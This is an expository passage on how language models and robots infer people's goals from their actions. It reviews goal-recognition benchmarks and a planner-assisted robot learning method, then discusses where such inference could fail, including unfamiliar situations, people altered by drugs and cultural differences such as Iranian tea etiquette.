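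In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how well such models infer goals from actions. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models written puzzles about stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering parcels and running a dock. Each model read the rules, a list of possible goals and some or all of an agent's actions, then scored the goals. An answer counted as correct if the true goal scored highest or tied for highest. The researchers compared the models with a conventional program that counts landmarks, the steps an agent must take to reach a given goal.

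| Observer | Correct with 10% of the actions | Correct with all the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

The scores for few actions overstate how well the language models did. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4 named almost five goals on average as equally likely, while the landmark program usually named one. GPT-4o did about as well as the landmark program when it was given very few actions, but its score hardly improved when it was given all of them. In Bayesian terms, it had a reasonable prior over what agents usually want in such places but barely used the likelihood of this agent's actions.

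The puzzles did not include a human score, but *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 29 hours of video from camera glasses. The 348 wearers followed scripts, so the researchers knew each goal. For example, someone might stand at a recycling bin holding a piece of polystyrene, wanting to look up whether it can go in. Given four options, people chose the right goal 93 per cent of the time and the best model 84 per cent. When models had to suggest the goal without options, only 55 per cent of their suggestions were relevant. A list of options makes the observer's task much easier, as it did for the people who interpreted ape gestures.

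In *MindPower* (2025), nine trained people clearly outscored every model at interpreting videos of human behaviour. The models tended to describe clothes and furniture but miss the direction of people's movements and the order of events, which an observer needs for inverse planning. The video tests used models such as GPT-4.1, so newer models may have narrowed these gaps.

If language models are better at predicting what people usually want than at interpreting a particular person's actions, it makes sense to give the second task to another system. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) does this for a robot that learns chores from one to three demonstrations. A model that handles both images and text proposes what the person might have intended, such as putting the utensils in a pot upright in order of size, and writes each proposal as a short program.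 A planner then works out what a fairly sensible agent with that intention could have done, and scores the proposal by how well it explains the demonstration. The model uses the scores to revise its proposals.

The planner compares what the person did with what she could have done. If she carries a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright all the way, the planner favours the proposal that she wanted it upright as well as on the coaster, because most ways of getting it there would have tilted it at some point.

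On a real robot arm, the system identified the intention behind three of four long tasks after one demonstration, compared with none without the planner's scores. After three demonstrations, it produced the right behaviour in 57 per cent of new scenes, compared with 10 per cent without the scores. In a simpler simulated world, it succeeded in 59 per cent of new scenes on tasks about where to put things, compared with 22 per cent without the scores. Its success rate fell to 24 per cent when the tasks also included conditions such as "if there is a triangle".

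People who watched the simulated demonstrations also made many mistakes in describing the tasks, but they were right more often than the system's best guess. The system matched them when it was allowed five guesses to their one. Its planner uses the Boltzmann rule for both the choice of plan and the movements that carry it out, so it has that rule's usual trouble with people who make the same mistake every time.

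### Where the borrowed assumptions should fail

A machine that has absorbed human assumptions from text and video should do best with the people and situations it has seen most often there. Gusmão and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models' ability to plan collapses when researchers replace the familiar names of objects and actions with meaningless ones, even though the puzzle is otherwise unchanged. If the models' ability to infer goals depends on familiarity in the same way, it will be least reliable in emergencies and in places transformed by new technology, where a helpful machine could do the most good or harm. A human bystander would struggle there too, but she could ask herself what she would want in that situation.

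A machine is also likely to misjudge people whose minds work differently from most. Some patients who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively. A machine that watches such a man at a casino will see the same behaviour as in any keen gambler, and may help him gamble more, for example by booking him a trip to Las Vegas. His family, who knew him before he took the drug, would say that it has changed him. Future technology might alter people far more than this, by editing their memories or connecting their brains to computers. Armstrong's non-human Alice, who wants Bob but does everything a woman who wants money would do, is implausible as a human being, but someone might be able to build her.

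Culture is a more immediate concern, because a model learns most about the societies that produce most of its data. British and Japanese viewers differed in how well they interpreted the same animated triangles, so a machine trained mainly on data from one society probably would not understand all others equally well. Researchers could measure the difference by repeating the camera-glasses test in many countries and comparing the scores.

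Asking people what they want won't always correct such errors. In Iran, politeness often requires a guest to refuse tea once or twice before accepting it. A machine that had learned about hospitality from American conversations would take the first refusal literally and remove the cup. If it then asked the guest whether she was sure, she would politely say yes, even if she wanted the tea.
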